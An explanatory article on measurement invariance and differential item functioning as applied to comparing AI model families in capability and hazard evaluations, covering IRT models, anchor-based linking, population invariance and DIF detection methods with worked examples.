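# Measurement invariance and differential item functioning across AI model families

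## What does it mean for a task to measure the same capability in two models?

A test has measurement invariance if, among test-takers of equal ability, the distribution of responses does not depend on which group they belong to. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea to check comparisons between groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of different languages. When a single question lacks invariance, the failure is called differential item functioning (DIF). Researchers now apply both ideas to language models, where the groups are model families. Models in a family share a developer or base lineage, and therefore share much of their training data, their tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes) and their post-training (the tuning that follows the initial training on text).

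The property matters whenever someone compares models' dangerous capabilities. Suppose two developers each submit a model to an assessor, who runs both on the same set of cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web server or recovering a key from a badly built cipher. Each model solves 60%. Concluding that the two are equally hazardous in terms of cyber skill assumes that 60% represents the same level of skill whichever developer trained the model. If one developer's training data included published solutions to a third of the tasks, that assumption is false, and the models differ in skill despite their equal scores.

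### A model of a single task

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, call one scored question or task an item. They call the skill behind the responses a latent ability, written θ, because nobody observes it directly and it has to be estimated from successes and failures. Item response theory (IRT) supplies the equations that connect the two. A common choice for pass-or-fail items is the two-parameter logistic model, which Birnbaum set out in 1968 and which Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, uses for his running example:

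$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

P is the probability that a test-taker of ability θ solves the item. The difficulty b is the ability level at which that probability is 50%, ignoring guessing. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. Rearranging gives ln(P/(1−P)) = a(θ−b), so the log-odds of success, measured in logits, are linear in ability. With a = 1, a test-taker one logit above an item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a test-taker one logit below solves it 27% of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts usually fix it by giving θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in one of the groups, which causes problems later.

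The formal definition of invariance does not depend on this model. In a paper of 1993 Meredith required that

$$F(x \mid \theta, g) = F(x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for all } x, \theta, g$$

where x stands for the responses, g for the group and F for the cumulative distribution function. Put plainly, once θ is known, the name of the family adds nothing to a prediction of the responses. Meredith took the condition from Mellenbergh, who in 1989 had used it to define the absence of item bias.

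Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same definition to language models. They say a test must meet it for comparisons between populations to be valid. When a test doesn't, they argue, either the test is flawed or what it is meant to measure differs between the groups. They mainly criticize the use of human personality and intelligence tests on AI systems, but they also raise the question for comparisons between models, since evaluators give the same benchmarks to thousands of differently built models.

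### Equal ability, unequal chances

In the two-parameter model, an item is invariant if a and b are each the same in both groups. Suppose a task has a = 1 in both families, but b = 0 for family A and b = 1 for family B. A model from family A with θ = 0.5 succeeds with probability 1/(1+exp(−0.5)), or 0.62, while a model from family B with the same θ succeeds with probability 1/(1+exp(0.5)), or 0.38. Since the two models have equal ability, the gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the task and is an example of DIF.

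The same gap can arise when the task is equally difficult for both families. If b = 0 for both, and the model from family A has ability θ = 0.5 while the model from family B has θ = −0.5, their chances of success are again 0.62 and 0.38. This time the task works well, and the gap reflects a real difference in ability, which psychometricians call impact. An analyst cannot tell the two cases apart from success rates on this task alone. They first have to match the models on ability using other items, then check whether a gap remains.

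Thissen's running example of this distinction is a spelling test taken by a thousand college students, from which he analyses 76 words. Among students of equal spelling ability, women had more trouble than men with "shrapnel", and men had more trouble than women with "velveteen". These differences don't show which group spells better overall.

The DIF in the worked task is uniform because a is the same for both families, so family A keeps an advantage of exactly one logit at every level of ability. (In percentage points the advantage shrinks towards the extremes. At θ = 3 the chances are 95% and 88%.) Non-uniform DIF arises when the discriminations differ. For example, if b = 0 for both families, with a = 1 for family A and a = 2 for family B, then family A is ahead by 27% to 12% at θ = −1, but family B is ahead by 88% to 73% at θ = 1. A developer who checked such a task on small, weak models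 would conclude that it favours family A, when it favours family B among the frontier models that a hazard assessment is for. Thissen found no sign of differing discriminations in the spelling data, so there the families differed only in difficulty.

A shift of one logit is a reasonable assumption. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares items in other languages with their English counterparts on two language-model benchmarks. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1.50 logits on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Pooled over both benchmarks, the shift changes the chance of success by about 22 percentage points at an item's own difficulty level, compared with 23 points at the corresponding place in the worked task. Because the study compares languages rather than model families, it shows how large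 such shifts can get on AI benchmarks but not how large they are between families.

With a shift of this size, the assessor's two models could both score 60% even though one is a full logit more capable. Suppose, for simplicity, that every task in the set has a = 1, with b = 0 for family A and b = 1 for family B. A score of 60% then puts the model from family A at θ = 0.41 and the model from family B at θ = 1.41. On a new task with a = 1 and b = 1 for both families, the model from family A would succeed 36% of the time and the model from family B 60% of the time.

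An analyst can tell from the responses that some items have shifted relative to others, but not that every item's difficulty has shifted by the same amount for family B. Adding one to every difficulty for family B and to the ability of every model in that family leaves each predicted chance of success unchanged, because the response model contains only the difference θ−b and so does not fix the scale's zero. Thissen relays De Boeck's warning that a majority of the items, or even a whole test, may be biased, and that analysts who take their standard from the majority will miss this. The analyst therefore needs anchor items, which are assumed to work alike in all groups, and the case for them has to come partly from outside the data.

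Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* notes that DIF in two or more items may also cancel out when it runs in opposite directions. If half of the cyber tasks favoured family A and the other half favoured family B to about the same degree, comparing the two totals of 60% could still be fair, even though comparing results on almost any single task would not be. Psychometricians call the net effect on the total score differential test functioning.

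### Four levels of invariance

Invariance comes in degrees, and the weaker degrees still permit some comparisons. The usual levels come from factor analysis, which models a response as linear in the ability θ, x = α + λθ + ε. The loading λ measures how strongly the response depends on the ability, α is an intercept, and ε is a residual with its own variance. In IRT, a(θ−b) = −ab + aθ, so the discrimination a corresponds to the loading and −ab to the intercept. Once two groups have equal discriminations, equal intercepts mean equal difficulties.

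| Level | Equal across groups | In the two-parameter model | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Number of abilities, and which items depend on which | The same θ behind the same items | None of scores |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Equal a | Spread of ability, and its relations with other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Equal a and b | Levels of ability |
| Strict | Residual variances as well | No separate counterpart | Observed scores, including their spread |

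Configural invariance fails if, for instance, one general skill drives success on all the cyber tasks in family A, while in family B exploit-writing and cryptography vary independently. There is then no single ability on which to compare the two families. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, likewise states that without configural invariance, scale scores cannot be compared across groups of people at all. An average score can easily hide the problem. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU contains 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a plain average gives more weight to law, and nobody has given a reason why law should be the better indicator of general intelligence.

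Metric invariance gives the families a common unit but not a common zero. According to *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a cross-cultural study of strain at work, it is required for comparing groups on a trait's spread and its relationships with other variables. With metric invariance, an assessor could test whether skill on the task set predicts success in a realistic network intrusion equally well in both families. The assessor could also compare family A's gain from one model generation to the next with family B's, but could not tell which family is more skilled.

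Calling two models "equally hazardous" compares their levels of capability, so it requires scalar invariance, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* describes as the basis for comparing group means. Items must have equal difficulties as well as equal discriminations across the two models, at least on enough items to connect the two scales. Linking, which places results from different task sets on one scale, has the same requirement.

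Strict invariance matters less here. *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, which compares two child-behaviour questionnaires, explains that most studies skip the test for it because residual variances have no bearing on differences in latent means. Thissen adds that the usual IRT models have no equivalent step. For a pass-or-fail item, this is because a and b determine the probability of success at every θ, and that probability determines the whole distribution of the response. Equal a and b therefore fully satisfy Meredith's condition for that item.

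Tasks with partial credit, such as a cyber range that awards points for each stage of an intrusion, need additional parameters. *Does strict invariance matter?* describes the procedure for ordered grades, which adds thresholds marking where one grade passes into the next. Sources differ on which parameters to test first. Thissen reports universal agreement that loadings or discriminations should be tested first, since a difference in intercepts means little when the lines have different slopes and cross somewhere anyway. However, *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory (MHI-5)* follows a published procedure for categorical data that tests thresholds before loadings. Both procedures end with a model in which thresholds and loadings are equal, but they can differ in where they locate a failure.

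### Two vocabularies for one problem

Factor analysts and IRT researchers started from different questions, which is why the literature has two sets of terms for the same problem. In the 1930s Thurstone wanted to know whether the factors he extracted from test batteries were real, and took invariance as a sign that they were. His successors test whole blocks of parameters at once, first all the loadings and then all the intercepts, and report the level of invariance reached. DIF analysis began in the 1970s with Lord, who asked whether particular questions on published tests were unfair to disadvantaged groups. It tests one item at a time to find the bad ones and set them aside. Thissen quotes Michael Edwards on the resulting difference in attitude: "IRT folks expect to find DIF, SEM folks hope they won't" (SEM is structural equation modelling, the wider framework that factor analysts use).

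In the vocabulary of measurement invariance, an item with DIF in its difficulty violates scalar invariance, and a test with a few such items has partial invariance. The terms "weak" and "strong" invariance vary in meaning between authors. Meredith's strong invariance includes equal intercepts, whereas Vandenberg and Lance (2000) used "strong" for equal loadings alone.

### What counts as a model family

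Meredith's definition applies to groups, but the assessor has two individual models. Groups are needed because a model has only one success rate per task, however often it repeats the task, and nobody can estimate both an ability and a task-specific shift from that one number. Estimating a and b separately for family B requires several models from that family, at different levels of ability. The assessor therefore has to decide which models belong to the same family.

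In human testing, the grouping variable usually comes from a source outside the test, such as a registration form or the language of the booklet. Those categories can be ambiguous too, but models are harder to sort. A developer can change the tokenizer and most of the training data between generations and keep the product name. Lineages also merge when people average the weights of two models or train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. A Llama model distilled from a Qwen model could reasonably be counted in both families.

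Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, assign models to five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi) by searching for the family's name in the model's identifier, and drop any model that matches no family or more than one. The Llama model just described would count as a Llama if its uploader had left "Qwen" out of the name. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that labels of this kind "may conflate architecture, training, data, and uploader practices". They reran the analysis without models whose names marked them as merged, distilled or otherwise derivative. Their main measure, an excess of reversed rankings between models of different families, changed by little more than two percentage points on any of five benchmarks, so openly labelled hybrids evidently did not produce the result. But this filter also relies on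 names, so it cannot catch a hybrid whose name doesn't show that it is one.

Comparing model families also differs from human testing in how the subjects are sampled. A sample of students can represent a population of students, and the margin of error refers to that population. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats model families as "a working grouping" and explicitly not as a probability sample from all possible families. Results on Qwen and Llama therefore carry no sampling guarantee for models from a developer outside the study.

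Mislabelling models' families also tends to shrink the estimated differences between families. If a fifth of the models labelled as family B behave like family A, the item difficulties estimated for the two families will usually be closer together than the true ones. Finding no differential item functioning is therefore weaker evidence of invariance when a study labels families by model name than when it records each model's descent.

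## What does linking two task sets assume about their items?

Both of the assessor's models attempted the same cyber tasks, but developers also write their own task sets, which they may run only on their own models. If developer A's model solves 70% of one set and developer B's model solves 50% of another, the percentages aren't directly comparable because the second set may be harder. Linking the two sets usually relies on anchor items that appear in both, and any fault in those items affects every comparison between the two families.

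### Aligning two scales through shared tasks

In the standard arrangement, one group takes test X, another takes test Y, and both take the anchors (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). The analyst first calibrates each test separately, fitting the response model once to family A's results on set X and the anchors, and once to family B's results on set Y and the anchors. Each calibration has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so an anchor will usually get two different difficulty estimates even if it works identically in both families.

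When an anchor does work identically, its two estimates agree up to a linear transformation and sampling error. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial on the method, calls this property parameter invariance. The analyst therefore looks for two numbers, u and v, that convert family B's scale into family A's:

$$\theta' = u\theta + v, \qquad b' = ub + v, \qquad a' = a/u$$

The conversion leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged, because a′(θ′−b′) equals a(θ−b). A simple choice for u is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in family A's run divided by their standard deviation in family B's run. Then v is the value that makes the anchors' mean difficulties in the two runs agree after conversion. With other methods, u and v are chosen to bring the anchors' whole success curves as close together as possible. In a simulation study for the testing company ACT, Hanson and Beguin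 compared two methods of each kind.

They also compared separate calibration with concurrent calibration, which fits all the data in one run and gives each anchor a single set of parameters. Concurrent calibration needs no conversion afterwards, but only because the analyst has built into the model the assumption that the anchors are invariant.

In the Rasch model, a version of IRT in which all items have the same discrimination, u equals 1, which leaves only the constant v to estimate. v is the anchors' mean difficulty in family A's run minus their mean difficulty in family B's run.

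### One faulty anchor among five

Suppose each run sets its zero at the average ability of its own family, and family B's models are on average one logit more capable than family A's. Invariant anchors will then look one logit easier in family B's run than in family A's. The table gives the estimates for five anchors, first with all five invariant and then with the fifth two logits harder for family B than for family A at equal ability.

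| Anchor | Family A's run | Family B's run, all invariant | Family B's run, fifth anchor shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Linking constant | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The faulty anchor moves the constant by 2/5, or 0.4 logits, so every model in family B ends up 0.4 logits too low on family A's scale. A model from family B with a true ability of 0.5 on that scale has a 50% chance of success on a task from set X with a difficulty of 0.5. Under the faulty link, the model's estimated ability is 0.1 and its predicted chance of success is 1/(1+exp(0.4)), or 40%. If the fifth anchor had been two logits easier for family B, the constant would have been 1.4 and the predicted chance 60%.

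Developer B would not notice the error by checking its model against its own tasks. Linking shifts the difficulties of set Y and the abilities of family B by the same constant, so predictions for family B on set Y do not change. The error appears only in comparisons between the two families, which are the reason for linking.

In the Rasch case, the error in the constant is the average DIF of the anchors, so adding good anchors reduces the effect of a bad one. With twenty anchors, a two-logit shift in one of them would move the constant by 0.1 logits and the predicted chance by less than three percentage points. Moses repeats a long-standing recommendation to use at least 20 anchors or 20% of the test, and advises testers to screen anchors for DIF and choose ones that represent the test and have a similar average difficulty. Adding anchors doesn't reduce the error if they share a cause of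 DIF, though. If developer A's training data contained solutions to a fifth of the tasks, and a fifth of the anchors came from those tasks, four of twenty anchors would be faulty and the error would be back at 0.4 logits.

### Why reordering is worse than a uniform shift

If every task is harder for family B by the same amount, the linking constant is wrong by that amount, and the error cannot be detected from the responses alone. However, the tasks keep their order of difficulty, and comparisons within a family remain correct. A single trustworthy outside measurement of the shift would be enough to correct every comparison between families.

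None of this holds when the order of difficulties changes. Suppose the five anchors, from easiest to hardest, have DIF of +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 logits for family B. Their order in family B is then the reverse of their order in family A. The shifts average zero and leave the spread of difficulties unchanged, so an analyst who looks only at means and standard deviations gets the correct constant of 1.0 and does not notice the reversal. The constant would become 1.5 if the analyst left out the first anchor, or 0.5 if the analyst left out the fifth.

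No choice of u and v can fix this, because a linear transformation with positive u preserves order. Even when the constant is right on average, predictions for single tasks can be badly wrong. If a task is two logits harder for family B than the link implies, a model with a predicted 50% chance of success actually has a 12% chance. That matters for hazard assessment, where one task, such as escaping from a sandbox, may count for more than the average of all the others.

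An analyst can try to avoid the problem by choosing anchors with a stable order. To link English with each other language, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* anchors on the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least across languages. This should keep the worst reordering out of the link, but it doesn't protect against a uniform shift, which leaves ranks unchanged. The other, less stable three quarters of the items also remain in the test, and the linking constant may describe them poorly.

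### What the two task sets must have in common

Good anchors are not enough if the sets measure different things. Moses lists six requirements for equating, the strictest form of linking, after which scores from two tests are interchangeable:

- The tests measure the same construct.
- Test-takers sit them under the same conditions.
- The tests have equal and high reliability.
- It makes no difference to test-takers of any given ability which test they take.
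- The conversion is the same whichever subpopulation the analyst uses to estimate it.
- Converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score.

He treats these as goals that real tests rarely meet in full. Cyber task sets from two developers would probably fail the first two of these goals. One set might consist mostly of finding flaws in source code, while the other requires moving through a network over several hours. The conditions Moses lists for people include instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids, and the natural counterparts for a model are its prompt, token budget and tools. A link between such sets is closer to what Moses calls a concordance, such as the table that converts scores between the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. A concordance makes the scales comparable for the whole group that supplied the data, but not necessarily for any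 subgroup.

The arithmetic of linking works on any two sets of scores, including random numbers, so a successful calculation is no evidence of a shared construct. The correlation between the sets is more informative, provided that some models take both. Moses shows that a linear alignment of two scores reduces the uncertainty of predicting one from the other by the proportion

$$1-\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

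where ρ is their correlation. Halving the uncertainty takes a correlation of 0.875. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is zero, so converting a model's score on set X would predict its score on set Y no better than guessing the average. The models behind the correlation matter as well. A sample that runs from very small models to the frontier can produce a high correlation on almost any pair of benchmarks, even if the two sets rank the frontier models quite differently.

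### Population invariance

The anchor design also depends on how family A would do on set Y and how family B would do on set X, which nobody has measured. The analyst fills this gap by assuming that relationships observed in one family hold in the other. In the version that Moses calls chained, the analyst uses family A's data to convert scores on X to scores on the anchors, uses family B's data to convert scores on the anchors to scores on Y, and assumes that both conversions apply to both families.

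Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, turned this assumption into something measurable. If two tests are equatable, the function that converts scores on X into scores on Y should be the same whichever subpopulation supplies the data. Where it isn't, they measure the disagreement at each score x by the root mean square difference:

$$\mathrm{RMSD}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,[e_g(x)-e(x)]^2}}{\sigma_Y}$$

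Here e_g is the linking function estimated on group g alone, e is the function estimated on everyone, w_g is the group's share of the test-takers, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of scores on Y. A value of 0.15 means the groups' functions typically differ from the common one by 15% of a standard deviation. A related measure, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the root.

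Dorans and Holland show that when the groups' linking functions are parallel straight lines, the measure depends only on the standardized gaps between the groups on the two tests. Suppose family B trails family A by 0.5 standard deviations on set X but by only 0.1 on set Y. The two families' linking functions then lie 0.4 standard deviations apart. If family B trailed by the same amount on both sets, the functions would coincide, however large that amount was. Impact, the real difference between groups, therefore doesn't by itself violate population invariance.

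Because the RMSD weights families by their share of the models, it can be small even when the common function fits a small family poorly. In this example, the RMSD is 0.2 when each family supplies half the models and the common function is midway between theirs. If family B supplies only 5% of the models, the common function moves much closer to family A's and is 0.38 standard deviations from family B's, but the RMSD falls to 0.09. Kolen and Brennan, whose criticism Moses reports, therefore recommend comparing the groups' functions directly with each other. An assessor who links a new developer's tasks using mostly older developers' models should also make this comparison.

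Even with thousands of test-takers, estimates of population invariance can be too noisy to show whether a link is invariant. von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, compared men with women on two forms of a 40-question licensing exam, each taken by about 5,400 people. Half a score point, the smallest difference that would remain after rounding, was 0.07 standard deviations. The RMSD never exceeded 0.05, which suggests that the link was invariant, but the upper end of its confidence interval was above 0.07 at most scores. With samples of 500, the standard error of REMSD was 0.10 to 0.12, larger than the difference they wanted to rule out. Studies of language models often have fewer than 500 models across all families.

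### One number per model

AI researchers have begun to link benchmarks on a large scale. Many do so through models that were run on several benchmarks, since running one model on two tests is much easier than having one person sit both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), for example, calibrates subsets of a large item bank separately and rescales them to one metric. It describes the link as highly robust because its models answer every item, whereas human testing has to rely on smaller anchor sets. Complete responses remove one source of error, but they don't make an item equally difficult for every model family.

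Models measured on both task sets can at least show whether a single constant is enough to link the two sets. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the link between two versions of the time horizon published by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For seven systems measured on both versions, the slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a constant shift would have been the wrong correction. Seven systems are very few, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 to 31 common systems. He recommends choosing them from different model families and across the range of scores.

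Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link far more data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, so the method's assumptions affect a widely used comparison of frontier models. Their model is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This has the form of the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and an average score in place of a pass or fail. They fit it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible pairs. To fix the scale, they give WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

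The model gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all developers, so it assumes scalar invariance at the level of benchmarks. Some of the results are evidence against this assumption. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the model predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests both image and text understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different skills. Two models with the same C_m can have different expected scores on a benchmark depending on who built them, which is what DIF would look like if the benchmark were a single item.

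They mention an invariance property that their method does not verify, but it concerns how a benchmark is divided rather than differences between model families. If someone splits a benchmark arbitrarily into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit effectively gives the original benchmark double weight, although no response has changed. Item-level data would help with that problem, and a test for DIF would also need it.

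An analyst could use the available data to let a benchmark's difficulty vary by developer and see whether the fit improves, but the estimates would be rough. There are about 35 scores per benchmark, or roughly four per developer if they were spread evenly over the eight laboratories that the paper names. Because the scores are averages over questions, the analyst could not identify which questions cause a gap. Nor could the analyst tell whether a developer's advantage on every benchmark is genuine, because the model would absorb it into C_m. The scores that Epoch AI collected from outside sources also generally come from runs with different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), which further complicates the analysis. The data are even less useful for cyber capability, because most scores on Cybench, the collection's dedicated cybersecurity benchmark, cluster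 near the bottom of the scale, where models of quite different skill get similar scores.

The paper's robustness checks address other questions. Replacing WinoGrande with another benchmark changes the estimates very little, but WinoGrande only sets the scale's zero and unit. The benchmarks are linked through the models tested on several of them. A more relevant check compares benchmarks on which frontier developers publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that was not statistically significant. For comparison, the yearly gain at the frontier was 0.55 units. Because this result is an average over all developers, it provides little evidence about whether any one of them gained more than the rest.

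### Carrying a scale forward

Re-estimating everything each time a new benchmark arrives would change the meaning of old results. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), avoid this with fixed-parameter calibration, a method from human testing. They fit a multidimensional IRT model, in which success can depend on several abilities, to a first dataset using a pool of reference models. They then group similar items and keep the most representative one from each group as an anchor. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its parameters while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed. They can then estimate a new model's abilities and predict its accuracy on the full datasets from its answers to the anchors alone.

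Habba and colleagues tested 395 models on the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions came within two to three percentage points of the true accuracy on average. The rank correlation between predicted and true orderings was 0.94 on the Leaderboard and 0.98 on MMLU. Averaging a model's accuracy on 100 randomly chosen questions gave 0.91 and 0.98, so the psychometric model did not improve the ranking on MMLU at that size. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so their anchors are the whole test. The choice of anchors mattered more, since errors grew substantially when they picked the most discriminating items instead of representative ones. This fits the standard advice for human tests.

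The project's page reports accuracy for all test models together, not for each family separately. An average error of two to three points could include a large error in one family. For example, if 90% of the models had an error of 2 points and the other 10%, all from one family, had an error of 10 points, the average would be 2.8 points.

Even a good result for every family would not establish invariance, because the method predicts scores, while the assessor wants to compare abilities. Suppose family B's training data included much of MMLU. Its models would do unusually well on both the anchors and the full exam, so the anchors would predict their scores accurately, but their estimated ability would be too high. Fixing the anchors' parameters would carry this error into later steps, since those parameters are never updated with new evidence.

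Frontier models pose a related problem, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses. The study calibrates a fixed anchor set with the Rasch model on a panel of reference models, keeping only items that at least one panel model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. If a model is much stronger than the panel, few anchors are near its level, so the estimate of its ability is imprecise. The study therefore generates new items at that level and links them to the existing scale. However, if the only models strong enough to calibrate those items come from one developer, the difficulty estimates at the top of the scale will be based on that developer's models alone, and will then be used to score the next developer's model.

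Errors also build up over a chain of links. Habba and colleagues found no growth in error along their chains, but they put existing datasets in random order, so later datasets did not come with new generations of models. According to Moses, the SAT program dealt with drift between 1994 and 2016 by linking each new form to four old ones, so that a faulty link would stand out. An assessor could similarly estimate the constant from each of several anchor sets from different sources. Disagreement among the constants would point to a faulty set.

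## How is differential item functioning detected?

To check whether an anchor is faulty, an analyst has to compare models of equal ability from the two families on that item. Tests for DIF differ in how they match models on ability and in whether they can detect non-uniform DIF.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel introduced this test in biostatistics in 1959, and Holland and Thayer applied it to test items in 1988. The analyst sorts test-takers into strata of similar ability, usually by total score, and compares the two groups within each stratum. Suppose an assessor has 60 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from each family and can form three strata, each with 20 checkpoints per family. The results on one cyber task are as follows.

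| Stratum | A solves | A fails | B solves | B fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 2.25 |
| High | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 2.67 |

In the low stratum, family A's odds of success are 8/12 and family B's are 4/16, which gives the ratio of 2.67. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate pools the strata into a common odds ratio:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k s_{Ak}\, f_{Bk}/N_k}{\sum_k f_{Ak}\, s_{Bk}/N_k}$$

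where s and f are a family's successes and failures in stratum k, and N is the number of checkpoints in the stratum. The numerator is (8×16 + 12×12 + 16×8)/40 = 10 and the denominator is (12×4 + 8×8 + 4×12)/40 = 4, so α is 2.5. Without DIF it would be close to 1.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to its own scale:

$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln \hat\alpha$$

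The factor comes from the ETS scale for item difficulty, which has a standard deviation of 4. Dividing logits by 1.7 turns them roughly into standard deviations of a normal curve, and 4/1.7 is 2.35. For the cyber task, Δ is −2.15, and the minus sign means that the task is harder for family B. ETS sorts items into three classes:

- **A, negligible:** Δ is smaller than 1 in size, or does not differ significantly from 0.
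- **C, large:** Δ is at least 1.5 in size, and significantly greater than 1 in size.
- **B, moderate:** all other items.

If models in family A solve an item half the time, a Δ of −1 means that equally able models in family B solve it about 40% of the time, and a Δ of −1.5 means about 35%.

The cyber task falls in class B. Its Δ of −2.15 is large enough for class C, but the estimate is too imprecise. The usual variance formula, by Robins, Breslow and Greenland, gives ln α a standard error of 0.40, and therefore Δ a standard error of 0.94. Δ is 2.3 standard errors from 0, which rules out class A, but only 1.2 standard errors beyond −1, and class C requires 1.64 (a one-sided test at the 5% level). With the same success rates but 36 checkpoints per family in each stratum instead of 20, the task would be in class C.

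Sources differ on whether the rule includes the significance test. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators, includes it, but *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the same cut-offs for size alone, which would put the task in class C. Size classes exist because a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference significant. In a small sample, however, a large Δ may be mostly noise, so an assessor with few models should keep the significance test and report the standard error.

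*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) sorts language models into three ability bands and applies the Mantel–Haenszel test to their responses on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It replaces the standard cut-offs with ones based on 5,000 sets of responses, simulated from a fitted IRT model without DIF using the real group labels. The simulations show how large ln α gets by chance for each item. A stricter cut-off, which the largest ln α across all tested items exceeds in only 5% of simulations, limits the risk of even one false alarm.

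However, broad bands can create apparent DIF. If family A's models are on average half a logit more able than family B's within a band, an invariant item with a discrimination of 1 will have an odds ratio of about 1.6 and a Δ of about −1.2. Matching on the exact total score avoids this problem in the Rasch model, because the total contains all the information about ability in the responses. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of detection methods, note that this does not hold for the two-parameter model, where two AI models with the same total can have solved items of different discrimination.

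SIBTEST, a related method, compares success rates rather than odds. It matches test-takers on their score on the other items, then averages the gap in success rate between the groups across the strata. It uses a regression to correct for remaining differences in ability. Without that correction, the average for the cyber task is 0.20, because family A's success rate is 20 percentage points higher in every stratum. The usual cut-off for large DIF is 0.088.

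### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. The earlier task has a difficulty of 0 for both families but a discrimination of 1 for family A and 2 for family B. Family A does better at θ = −1, and family B does better by the same amount at θ = 1. With equal numbers of models from each family at θ = −1, 0 and 1, the expected odds ratios are 2.72, 1 and 0.37. These cancel in the pooled estimate, so α is 1 and Δ is 0.

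Swaminathan and Rogers proposed logistic regression in 1990 as a test that covers both kinds of DIF. For each item, the analyst fits

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,\theta G$$

where θ is an observed estimate of ability, such as the standardized total score, and G is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. β₂ is the difference between the families at θ = 0, and β₃ shows how that difference changes with ability. In the task just described, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 1. If the discriminations were equal and the task were one logit harder for family B, β₂ would be −1 and β₃ would be 0.

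Likelihood-ratio tests compare the full model with versions that leave out one or both group terms. The analyst leaves out both terms to test for any DIF, and only β₃ to test for non-uniform DIF. If β₃ is not needed, the analyst can test β₂ alone for uniform DIF.

When the strata in the Mantel–Haenszel example are scored −1, 0 and 1, logistic regression gives β₂ = −0.92 and β₃ = 0. Multiplying β₂ by 2.35 gives the Δ of −2.15, so the two methods agree on this task.

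Detection methods do not always agree on how to classify the size of differential item functioning. A common measure for logistic regression is the gain in R² (roughly, the share of variation that the model explains) from adding the group terms. Zumbo and Thomas set the cut-offs at 0.13 and 0.26, whereas Jodoin and Gierl later set them at 0.035 and 0.07. An item with a gain of 0.10 is negligible by the first standard and large by the second. Cichrová and colleagues find similar inconsistencies in simulations and argue for revising the cut-offs so that different methods give comparable classes.

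### Tests that model ability as latent

IRT tests treat ability as an unobserved variable and estimate it together with the item parameters. The analyst gives the anchors the same a and b in both families, fixes family A's ability distribution at a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimates family B's. The analyst then tests whether the parameters of the item under study differ between the two families.

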